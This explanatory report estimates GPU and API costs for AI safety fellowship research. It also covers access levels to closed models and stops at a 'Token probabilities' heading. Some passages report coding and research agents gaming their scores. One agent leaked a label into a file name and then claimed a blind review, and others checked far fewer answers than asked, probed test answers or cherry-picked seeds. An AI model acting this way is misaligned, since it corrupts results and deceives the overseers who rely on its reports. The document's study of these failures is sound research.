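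Small balances also help because credit with one provider usually can't be spent with another. A fellow with $5,000 in OpenAI credits can't use them to rent a GPU or query Claude, so if her project changes direction in week four, she may be unable to use what's left. A program can avoid most of this problem by topping up accounts as fellows need them, but one that receives donated credits may not have that option. Public clusters have similar restrictions, since a NAIRR start-up project covers only one resource and UKRI's hours expire after three months.

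Newcomers also spend money while they learn. Kane went through several setups before he found one he liked. In an early one, closing his laptop stopped whatever he was running on the remote machines. He also regrets not keeping a log of his mistakes, because it might have spared him some repeated runs. Programs can shorten this stage by having staff who answer questions. At MATS, the compute administrators help with accounts and technical problems and write documentation. The advertised salary of $130,000 to $200,000 suggests that MATS takes the job seriously.

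A fellow can also spend too little. It took Kane a while to see that overnight runs on two GPUs were slowing him down when MATS would have paid for 32. Usage limits and alerts can't correct underspending, but a mentor or compute administrator who notices that a fellow has spent very little of her budget could ask why.

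## What GPU budgets allow and rule out

Programs set compute budgets in dollars, so the number of GPU-hours a fellow can use depends on rental prices, which change from month to month. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on October 16, 2026. At that price, the $20,000 that each autumn 2026 MATS fellow has for ten weeks buys about 7,300 GPU-hours, enough to run four H100s continuously for the whole program.

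A fellow may well pay more, because the index gives more weight to large rentals and fellows rent in small amounts. EconoTimes also reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, from 36 listings by 34 providers. At that rate, $20,000 buys under 5,700 GPU-hours. RunPod, the service Kane used, charges $4.39 an hour for an H100 SXM on its Secure Cloud and from $2.69 on its Community Cloud. The slower PCIe version costs $2.89 on Secure Cloud and from $1.99 on Community Cloud. The costs below assume $2.74 an hour unless they give another price.

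Prices can also move a lot within one fellowship. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs for rent by the hour were sold out. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 price on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7, 2026. A fellow who held $20,000 unspent through that month could buy about 1,300 fewer GPU-hours at the end of it than at the start.

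### Whether the model fits in memory

Money isn't the only constraint, because the model also has to fit in the GPU's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB), and a fellow with a larger model must spread it over several GPUs and pay for all of them. For a model with $N$ parameters, the memory in bytes is roughly

$$\text{to run it: } 2N \qquad\qquad \text{to fine-tune all of it: } 16N$$

Running a model takes two bytes of GPU memory per parameter because researchers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per parameter. The GPU also has to hold the parameter's gradient, another 16-bit number, which indicates how changing the parameter would affect the model's error. Adam, the standard optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), also needs a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages based on past gradients. Each of these three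 numbers takes four bytes.

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB to run, which fits easily on one H100, and 128 GB for full fine-tuning, which requires two. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB to run and 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning. Fourteen H100s have exactly 1,120 GB, but that leaves no space for the activations, so in practice a fellow would rent two machines with eight GPUs each, at about $44 an hour.

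LoRA avoids most of this memory use because only the small matrices it adds need gradients and the optimizer's extra numbers. If those matrices amount to 1 percent of the model's parameters, fine-tuning takes a little over 17 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 151 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Storing the larger model's frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 reduces its total to 46 GB, which fits on a single H100, but makes the weights somewhat less precise.

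Renting one GPU with more memory can be cheaper than renting two with less. 정 gives the September 7 price of an H200, which has 141 GB, as $4.56 an hour, while two H100s would have cost $6.56. One H200 has just enough memory to fully fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model, but with only 13 GB left over, the fellow would have to train on small batches.

She can also use less GPU memory if she accepts a longer training run. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long it would take to pre-train several models on university GPUs, by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. It also tests offloading, which moves some of the data structures used in training to the computer's main memory and copies them back as the GPU needs them. With offloading, a 2.8-billion-parameter model can train on one RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 GB of memory, but the full run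 would take 1,515 days. A 6.9-billion-parameter model, which needs about 110 GB by the formula, would not train on any single GPU tested.

### From 20 minutes to 47 years on one GPU

Once the model fits, the cost depends on the amount of arithmetic. For each token, the model takes about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to compute the gradients. Training $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations, and

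$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{6ND}{3600 \times F \times u}$$

Here $F$ is the GPU's maximum number of operations per second, and $u$ is its utilization, the share of that maximum it reaches in practice. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research organization Epoch AI multiply the same expression by a rental price to estimate what AI companies spend on training. An H100 can perform about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization it performs about $1.42 \times 10^{18}$ in an hour.

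| Training job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost | Runs that $20,000 pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | $0.92 | over 21,000 |
| Pre-train 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 84 | $231 | 86 |
| Pre-train 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $11,300 | 1 |
| Pre-train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $1.13 million | 0 |

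On one GPU, the fine-tuning job takes about 20 minutes and the largest pre-training job would take 47 years. LoRA would shorten the fine-tuning only somewhat, because gradients still have to pass back through the frozen weights. LoRA needs about four operations per parameter per token instead of six.

The three pre-training jobs use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. A model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the tokens, so it costs a hundred times as much to train, and the largest model a fellow can afford grows more slowly than the budget. With $20,000, a fellow could pre-train a model of about 9.3 billion parameters at most. The limit would rise to about 14 billion with MATS's winter 2027 ceiling of $48,000, and to 18 billion with the $75,000 that the Astra Fellowship offers over five months.

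These would also be poor models for their size. Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a fellow who spent half her budget training a 7-billion-parameter model would get a much weaker model than those she could download for free. She would only do it if she were studying pre-training itself.

Only the 7-billion job is close enough to the limit for the assumptions to matter much. At RunPod's $4.39 an hour it would cost about $18,100, so a $20,000 budget would still cover it once. The cost also depends on utilization. Even at $2.74 an hour, the run would exceed the budget if utilization fell below about 23 percent, and at 15 percent it would cost about $30,000. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, but they chose that range for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and slower connections.

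Khandelwal and colleagues' timings are more encouraging. They estimate that eight H100s could pre-train Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight research model, in 32 days. That is 6,144 GPU-hours, or about $16,800. Pythia's developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives some 8,700 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilization, so a well-tuned run can exceed that utilization. But the tuning is difficult. For each model and set of GPUs, Khandelwal and colleagues tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, and on average the best was 2.3 times as fast as the median one. If a fellow's run took 2.3 times as long, it would cost nearly $39,000.

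The run would also take up more than a third of a 12-week program. With four H100s instead of eight, it would take 69 days, leaving 15 days for everything else.

### What fits comfortably

Most fine-tuning projects cost very little per run. In the owl experiment by Anthropic's fellows, a student model acquired a teacher's preference from sequences of numbers. A fellow could repeat it with 8-billion-parameter models, having the teacher write 10,000 sequences of 100 tokens and training the student on them for ten passes. Each run would use 10 million training tokens, the same as the fine-tuning job in the table. Testing five animals, two base models and three random starting points would take 30 runs, or about ten GPU-hours, for $28. If each run begins on a newly rented machine that takes six minutes to start, startup adds three GPU-hours.

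The hypothetical project on bad medical advice is also cheap to train. Its 81 runs take 27 to 101 GPU-hours in total, or $74 to $277. A fellow in MATS's autumn cohort could afford to repeat all the training 70 times, but would also have to pay for judging and for the GPU time to generate the tuned models' answers.

Studying a model's activations takes little computation but can require a lot of storage. An 8-billion-parameter model might have 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 262 kilobytes per token. If the fellow in the invented project saved all of these numbers for her 19.4 million tokens of answers, she would need about 5.1 terabytes, more than twice the size of Kane's network drive. For a persona vector she needs only averages, which she can update as the model runs. But some interpretability methods train a second model on stored activations,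 and a fellow using one would have to save fewer layers or tokens, or rent more storage.

### Where the rest of the money goes

Kane and his teammate had $24,000 and asked for $3,000 more. At the October 2026 price, $27,000 would pay for about 9,850 H100-hours, 97 times the upper estimate for training in the invented project. Even if a single run can cost a dollar, frequent experiments on many GPUs could account for a budget this large. An experiment on 32 GPUs for half an hour, the way Kane liked to work, uses about 19 GPU-hours including startup and costs about $53. Two fellows who each ran three of these a day would spend about $26,500 in 12 weeks. This is only a rough comparison, because some of the pair's budget must have gone on APIs and GPU prices were different in early 2026.

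A fellow has several reasons to run so many. She needs to repeat a result with different random starting points, or seeds. She may also need a parameter sweep, which means running the same experiment under many settings, such as different learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters). And she will sometimes discover a mistake that forces her to do the whole thing again. If she does all of this at full size, the costs multiply:

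$$\text{total} = \text{cost of one run} \times \text{settings} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{attempts}$$

Using 12 settings, three seeds and three attempts multiplies the cost of a single run by 108. The fine-tuning job goes from 92 cents to about $100, which is negligible for any program. The 1-billion pre-training job goes from $231 to about $25,000. A $20,000 budget would cover 86 single runs of that job, but not the full experiment.

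Researchers can avoid much of this by trying settings on a smaller model or a shorter run and saving the extra seeds for the end. AI companies also do some of their testing at small scale, but they still spend most of their money before the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development computing spending at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, respectively. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

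The companies spent about four to ten dollars in total for every dollar they spent on a final run. If a fellow's project followed the same pattern, $20,000 would leave $1,900 to $4,500 for the experiments in her paper, which is still enough for a great deal of fine-tuning. But the 7-billion-parameter pre-training run would require a total budget of $50,000 to $118,000, so in practice $20,000 rules it out.

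The company figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research computing.

Fellows may be less extreme, however. A company's research budget pays for many projects, including some that lead to no product, while a fellow usually has one question and can often start from a published method and a model that already works. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders might similarly save on exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits this, although Z.ai's doesn't. The comparison is also loose because a fellow's "final" experiment already contains many repetitions, like the 81 runs in the invented project.

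On the other hand, newcomers make mistakes that experienced engineers don't, and some teams may explore for as long as Kane's did. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs do less useful work per hour during research than in a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The multiplier for fellows is probably smaller than for the companies, but still large enough to ruin a plan that ignores it. A fellow who reserved half her GPU money for the final experiments would be planning for much less exploration than any of the three companies needed.

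### Why reinforcement learning costs more

RL is expensive partly because the model writes its attempts one token at a time. This uses a GPU inefficiently, because the chip spends much of its time moving parameters out of memory and relatively little on arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for RL in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a fellow trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. Training takes 500 steps, and at each step the model makes eight 1,000-token attempts at each of 64 tasks, for a total of 256 million tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on, so the run requires about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At 10 percent utilization, it takes 46 GPU-hours and costs $126.

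This is about 137 times the cost of the fine-tuning job in the table, for a model of the same size. The run takes 34 times as many operations, and each one costs four times as much because utilization is 10 percent instead of 40. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, as it easily could on a long programming problem, the run costs about $1,260.

RL experiments are also hard to shorten. Suppose a fellow is studying reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering the test that grades its program. She may not know whether the model will discover such a trick until the run is nearly over, and a run in which it doesn't uses as much compute as one in which it does.

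So it isn't surprising that a few RL fellows in Kane's cohort each spent $40,000 or more. At $1,260 a run, $40,000 pays for about 32 runs, fewer than the settings, seeds and attempts in the earlier example would require. At the October price, it would keep an eight-H100 machine running continuously for nearly 11 weeks. MATS must have approved a lot of extra money for these fellows.

Newer budgets make this kind of project easier to afford. The $20,000 for autumn 2026 would cover half of it, and the winter 2027 ceiling of $48,000 would cover it all. Anthropic's $60,000 and the Astra Fellowship's $75,000 would leave money to spare. A fellow with less money can use a smaller model, shorter tasks or fewer attempts per task, but a small model may never find the trick the fellow wants to study.

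### Safety questions that need pre-training

Some safety questions are about what a model learns during pre-training. For example, a fellow might want to know whether a developer can prevent a model from learning dangerous biology by removing the relevant texts from its training data. She would have to pre-train at least two models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and compare them.

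With 1-billion-parameter models and three seeds each, the six runs would cost about $1,400, which she could afford several times over. But a model this small, trained on 20 billion tokens, may learn so little biology that filtering makes no visible difference. With 7-billion-parameter models, one pair would cost about $22,600, already more than $20,000, and three seeds of each would cost about $68,000. One pair of 70-billion-parameter models would cost over $2.2 million, more than the combined compute budgets of 100 autumn MATS fellows.

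A cheaper design is to continue training an existing pre-trained model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take about 34 GPU-hours and cost $92. This works well if the fellow wants to test how adding something, such as many documents that describe AI systems as deceptive, changes the model's behavior. It works less well for the biology question, because the downloaded model was probably trained on the texts she wanted to leave out. Further training can make a model stop using what it has learned, but then she would be testing a different safeguard.

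A public cluster could also help. UKRI offers a successful applicant 10,000 GPU-hours, which would be worth about $27,400 at the October H100 price. If the machines ran as efficiently as in the table, that would be enough to pre-train two 7-billion-parameter models, allowing one comparison with no repeats. Almost no GPU-hours would be left for tests, so the fellow would need to settle the design beforehand.

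### How university researchers compared in 2024

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed academics about their computing resources in April 2024. Their 50 respondents came from 35 institutions, and about 60 percent were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days.

A $20,000 budget gives a MATS fellow about as many GPUs as the typical respondent had, but continuously for ten weeks. The fellow's GPUs are also newer. Only 10 percent of respondents reported access to H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four H100s train Pythia-1B in eight days, while four A100s take 18.

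Fellows mostly rent GPUs, while 85 percent of the academics surveyed had no budget for cloud computing and relied on their institution's machines. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said the wait was much longer around deadlines. One of Kane's half-hour experiments on 32 GPUs would take an academic with four GPUs four hours, plus the wait to get them.

Even so, the academics mostly ran experiments that fit a fellowship budget. Between 70 and 80 percent used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57 percent used them to analyze models. Only 17 percent reported pre-training models with under a billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters three out of five or lower, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as a sign that some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive.

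The survey is old for this field and probably wasn't representative. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, which may have attracted people with strong feelings about their GPUs. Resources also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

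Universities have one advantage over fellows because they can buy machines, which is cheaper than renting if people keep them busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon's cloud service for five years. Spread over every hour of those five years, buying costs about 57 cents per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff, and reserving costs $1.86.

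## What API credits allow and rule out

A fellow who studies a closed model doesn't rent GPUs for it. She pays the provider for tokens, at one price for the text she sends and a higher price for the text the model writes. If she makes $R$ runs, and a judge grades each one, then

$$\text{cost} = R\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + R\,(J_{\text{in}}\,q_{\text{in}} + J_{\text{out}}\,q_{\text{out}})$$

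Here $T$ is the number of tokens per run and $p$ is the price per token, and $J$ and $q$ are the corresponding values for the judge. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses the first half of this formula to compare the cost of different models, and counts a model's reasoning as output. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a one-line reply can cost as much as a page of text.

### A question set and an agent test

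In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a fellow wants to measure how often this model agrees with a user's false belief. She writes 500 prompts of 2,000 tokens each and samples ten answers per prompt, with an average length of 1,000 tokens. The 5,000 runs use 10 million input tokens ($40) and 5 million output tokens ($100), so sampling the answers costs $140.

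The judge might read 3,500 tokens per run (the prompt, the answer and some grading instructions) and write 20. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, grading adds $72. With Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, it adds $1.80.

Published projects of this kind are often just as cheap. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models for about $1,160. The API bill for *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) was $98.96, including over 6,300 calls to a cheap judge model. BlueDot's first grants are usually $50 to $100, so one at the top of that range would have covered it.

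Now suppose the fellow tests Opus 5.5 as an agent. She puts it in 15 simulated offices, runs each simulation 100 times and watches for sabotage. Each of the 1,500 runs uses 1 million input tokens and 30,000 output tokens and costs $4.60. The total is $6,900, of which $6,000 is for input. A $20,000 budget would pay for the question set 142 times but for the agent test only twice. Running the agent test on 16 models, the number in the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows, would cost $110,400 at this price.

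### Why long agent tasks cost so much

An agent works in steps, and before each step the model reads everything so far, including its instructions, its own earlier messages and the results of its commands. The provider charges for that reading every time. If the record grows by $c$ tokens per step, the total input over $n$ steps is

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

A 40-step run that adds 1,220 tokens per step uses 1 million input tokens in total, although the record is only about 49,000 tokens long at the end. An 80-step run would need almost 4 million, so doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the input.

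One million tokens is not much for an agent. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience data, the median trial took roughly 4 to 25 million tokens, depending on the agent and the instructions. Reading 12 million tokens at $4 per million costs $48 before discounts, so even MATS's winter 2027 ceiling of $48,000 would cover only 1,000 such runs.

Costs also vary a lot from run to run. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports a median cost of $0.61 per session but an average of $9.70, because a few very long sessions cost over $178 each. A fellow who budgets from the median could run out of money early. Research reviewed in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, because agents use extra tokens on things like rereading files and retrying. A fellow who gives agents impossible tasks to see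 whether they cheat should therefore expect a large bill.

A fellow can estimate the cost of a new task early by doing a trial run. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one eleven-cent trial run on a new task typically predicted the cost of other versions of the task to within 36 percent. Without a trial run, the typical error was 161 percent.

### Caching and batches

Caching is the best way to cut an agent's bill. The provider keeps the part of the record it has already processed, and the model can reuse it at the next step. Opus 5.5 charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the normal input price. *Think or Remember* (2026) accounts for this by pricing cached input separately. With a further term for storage, the cost of one 40-step run is

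$$\underbrace{48{,}800 \times \tfrac{\$5}{10^6}}_{\text{storing}} + \underbrace{951{,}600 \times \tfrac{\$0.20}{10^6}}_{\text{rereading}} + \underbrace{30{,}000 \times \tfrac{\$20}{10^6}}_{\text{output}} \approx \$1.03$$

With caching, the full agent test costs about $1,550 instead of $6,900. The model still works from the same text, so caching shouldn't affect the results. On Anthropic's API, a fellow can turn on caching by adding one field to each request. If the agent runs commands that take longer than five minutes, she can pay $8 per million tokens to store text for an hour, which raises the total to about $1,770.

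Deleting part of the record is riskier. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing. Deleting material would also change what the fellow is measuring.

Batch processing halves the price for requests that can wait, so the question set would cost $70. The answers should be just as reliable, but a fellow who makes a mistake in her prompt may not discover it until she has paid for all 5,000 answers, so she should try 20 at the normal price first. Batches work well for grading but poorly for agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the last, and a 40-step run would need 40 batches in a row.

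A fellow can also set a spending limit in her code. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a small project with 193 API runs, the code added up the cost so far before every call and would have stopped all runs at $150. The final bill was $83.38.

### Cheaper models and smaller samples

The table shows what both examples would cost at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices, excluding the cost of grading and assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

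| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Question set | Agent test, no caching | Agent test, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $350 | $17,250 | $4,590 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $280 | $13,800 | $2,820 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $140 | $6,900 | $1,550 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $70 | $3,450 | $920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $70 | $3,450 | $780 |
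| Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3.50 | $173 | $46 |

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports that the same 34 agent runs cost $449 on Opus 5.5, $102 on Sonnet 5.5 and $71 on Haiku 5.5. Haiku's prices are a fortieth of Opus's, but its runs cost about a sixth as much. Haiku may have needed more steps, or its prompts may have grown past 100,000 tokens, where its prices are five times as high.

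A fellow can't learn how Opus behaves by testing Haiku. Cheaper models are more useful for supporting roles, such as the judge or a simulated user, and for testing code before the real experiment. She can check a cheap judge by having a stronger model or a person grade a few hundred of the same answers.

She could also make fewer runs, but it matters which ones she cuts. Ten answers to one prompt tell her less than single answers to ten prompts. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the 95 percent margin of error on a rate is about

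$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model agrees with the user half the time and the two variances are equal, at 0.125. The full question set then has a margin of 3.3 percentage points. With two answers to each of the 500 prompts, the margin is 3.8 points and the cost falls to $28. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the cost is also $28, but the margin is 7.3 points.

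Detecting rare behavior takes large samples. If none of the 1,500 agents commits sabotage, the fellow can be 95 percent confident that the true rate in her scenarios is below about 0.2 percent. Running only 150 would cost a tenth as much but could only rule out rates above 2 percent, which isn't very reassuring for a model that millions of people use.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how small samples can hide a problem. Chen, who was an Anthropic fellow, and the two coauthors used tests of 200 to 300 questions to check that their safety training hadn't damaged a model's other abilities. The tests ran in minutes on one GPU, but at that size a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every run passed.

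### When renting GPUs is cheaper

A fellow using an open-weight model can often choose between an API and renting her own GPU. Renting is cheaper only if she keeps the GPU busy. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $0.012 per million output tokens at full utilization, $0.12 at 10 percent, and $1.23 at 1 percent. If an API charges $0.50 per million output tokens for the same model, renting is cheaper above about 2.5 percent utilization, ignoring input tokens and startup time.

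A fellow who sends many requests at once through vLLM can reach that, but one who types a single question at a time can't.

Renting makes most sense for a small model the fellow has tuned herself, since she already has a GPU and providers may not serve her version. In the invented project on bad medical advice, the tuned models write 19.4 million tokens of answers. Generating them at 10 percent utilization costs about $2.40, plus the time to load 81 models. If the question and instructions add 400 tokens to each answer, grading costs about $143 with Opus 5.5 as the judge and under $4 with Haiku 5.5.

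For a very large model, using an API is usually cheaper than renting GPUs unless the fellow has an enormous number of questions. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* paid $11.11 for about 40,000 answers from DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that needs at least eight H100s. The same money would rent eight H100s for half an hour, and loading the model would take up some of that time.

### What fellows' projects have cost

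Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether AI agents could find flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They built a benchmark from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited and ran ten models on it in simulation. Together, the models succeeded on 207 of the contracts. Anthropic has since run an updated version of the benchmark on its Mythos Preview model.

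The published costs come from a second experiment, on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Running a GPT-5 agent once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 a run. The agent found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulated money, about $220 more than the runs cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two, but Xiao and colleagues based their cost analysis on GPT-5 because its API was cheaper.

The fellows spent nearly all the money on contracts where the agent found nothing. They couldn't have avoided most of this, because they didn't know in advance which contracts had flaws. They had already narrowed the list to 2,849 from 23,500 contracts with public source code. Running the agent once on all 23,500 would have cost about $28,700 at the same price per run. Eight attempts at each of the 2,849 would have cost about $27,800, more than a MATS fellow's whole budget in autumn 2026.

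A second project cost far more. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did part of their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method closed:

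$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work over five days. They proposed ideas, trained small open-weight models and shared their findings on a forum. API calls and computing cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour.

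The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. So the $18,000 paid for an excellent score on one problem with two small models, and some ideas that may or may not be useful for larger models.

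Chen and colleagues used similar agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200. Each agent used about $4 of API inference an hour, so a team of five cost at most $960 over 48 hours, before GPUs. At September's H200 price of $4.56 an hour, keeping one GPU busy would have cost more than an agent's inference.

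For comparison, 28 safety researchers were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven problems that had a human idea to compare against, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

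### Coding agents as a research cost

Fellows use coding agents whatever they are studying. MATS paid for Kane's $200-a-month Claude Code subscription, and he advises other fellows to get one to avoid usage limits. Three months cost $600, or 5 percent of the $12,000 budget in his cohort. At API prices, 300 sessions over a fellowship would cost about $2,900 at *TraceLab*'s average cost per session but $183 at its median, so the subscription saves money mainly for people who run long sessions.

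Another fellow in Kane's cohort constantly used fast mode, which doubled the speed at six times the price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, an earlier price list, gives $30 and $150 per million input and output tokens for fast mode, and $2.50 and $12.50 for batches. Batches are half price, so fast mode was six times the normal rate of $5 and $25. For Opus 5.5, fast mode is only double the normal rate, so a fellow who spends her days waiting for an agent might now find it worthwhile.

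Kane's ability to supervise agents, not money, limited him to two main ones. He sometimes added a third or fourth for small jobs such as plotting, but when he tried four serious experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws because he couldn't keep track of them well enough.

The agents needed supervision. When Kane asked for a blind review, in which one agent has to work out what behavior a dataset shows without being told, his agent would put the name of the behavior in the file name and then report that the review had been blind. When he asked it to have another model check every answer in a set, it often had the model check fewer than 10 percent.

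### Whether automated research makes larger budgets useful

Kane could manage two agents, while Wen and colleagues ran nine with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The most likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' problem had an automatic score, so nobody had to judge each experiment as it finished. On a problem like that, a fellow could use far more compute than on experiments she supervises herself. One agent running day and night for 12 weeks at $22 an hour would cost about $45,000, close to MATS's winter 2027 ceiling.

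Agents still need some supervision because they learn to game the score. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Someone has to design tests that are hard to game, and Anthropic expects that evaluating ideas could replace proposing them as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

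Many safety questions have no such score. A fellow testing whether a model's apparent honesty would last under pressure has to decide what counts as evidence, and running more agents won't settle that. Extra spending doesn't reliably improve open-ended research either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three ordinary coding agents write 117 papers for about $9 each and compared them with papers that an automated research system produced for about $1,040 each. Of the papers by Claude Code, one of the three agents, 21 percent scored above the acceptance threshold for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, compared with 1 percent of the expensive system's papers.

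So automation probably raises useful spending a great deal for some fellows and very little for others. Kane's limit of two experiments dates from early 2026, and newer models may need less supervision. For a fellow whose problem has a good score, even the largest budgets could run out quickly. Wen and colleagues spent $18,000 in five days, and at that rate the $15,000 a month that Anthropic offers its fellows would last about four days.

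## Which models fellows can reach, and how deeply

However large their budget, fellows can buy only the kinds of access that a model's developer sells. For a closed model, that usually means sending text and reading the reply. Some safety questions require more, such as the model's activations, a version without safety training, or its training data. A fellow can get some of these by switching to an open-weight model, but others are almost impossible to get without working at the company.

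### Text in, text out

Black-box access is enough to find out whether a model does something harmful in a given situation, and the Anthropic fellows who ran the blackmail study needed nothing more. Almost anyone can buy it for a company's released models in countries where the company offers its API.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access to any system they examine. Black-box access works with any model, whatever its internal design, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the model would behave in practice.

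A fellow with an ordinary API account is testing the product as sold, which may behave differently from the underlying model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access that companies give outside evaluators. Fellows normally have its lowest level, which is testing a model only after its release. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on the commercial version can hide a model's capabilities, and that rate limits may stop an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

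*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study a system's filters separately from the model. If a fellow asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal, she may be unable to tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's parameters could run the model without the filter.

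### Token probabilities

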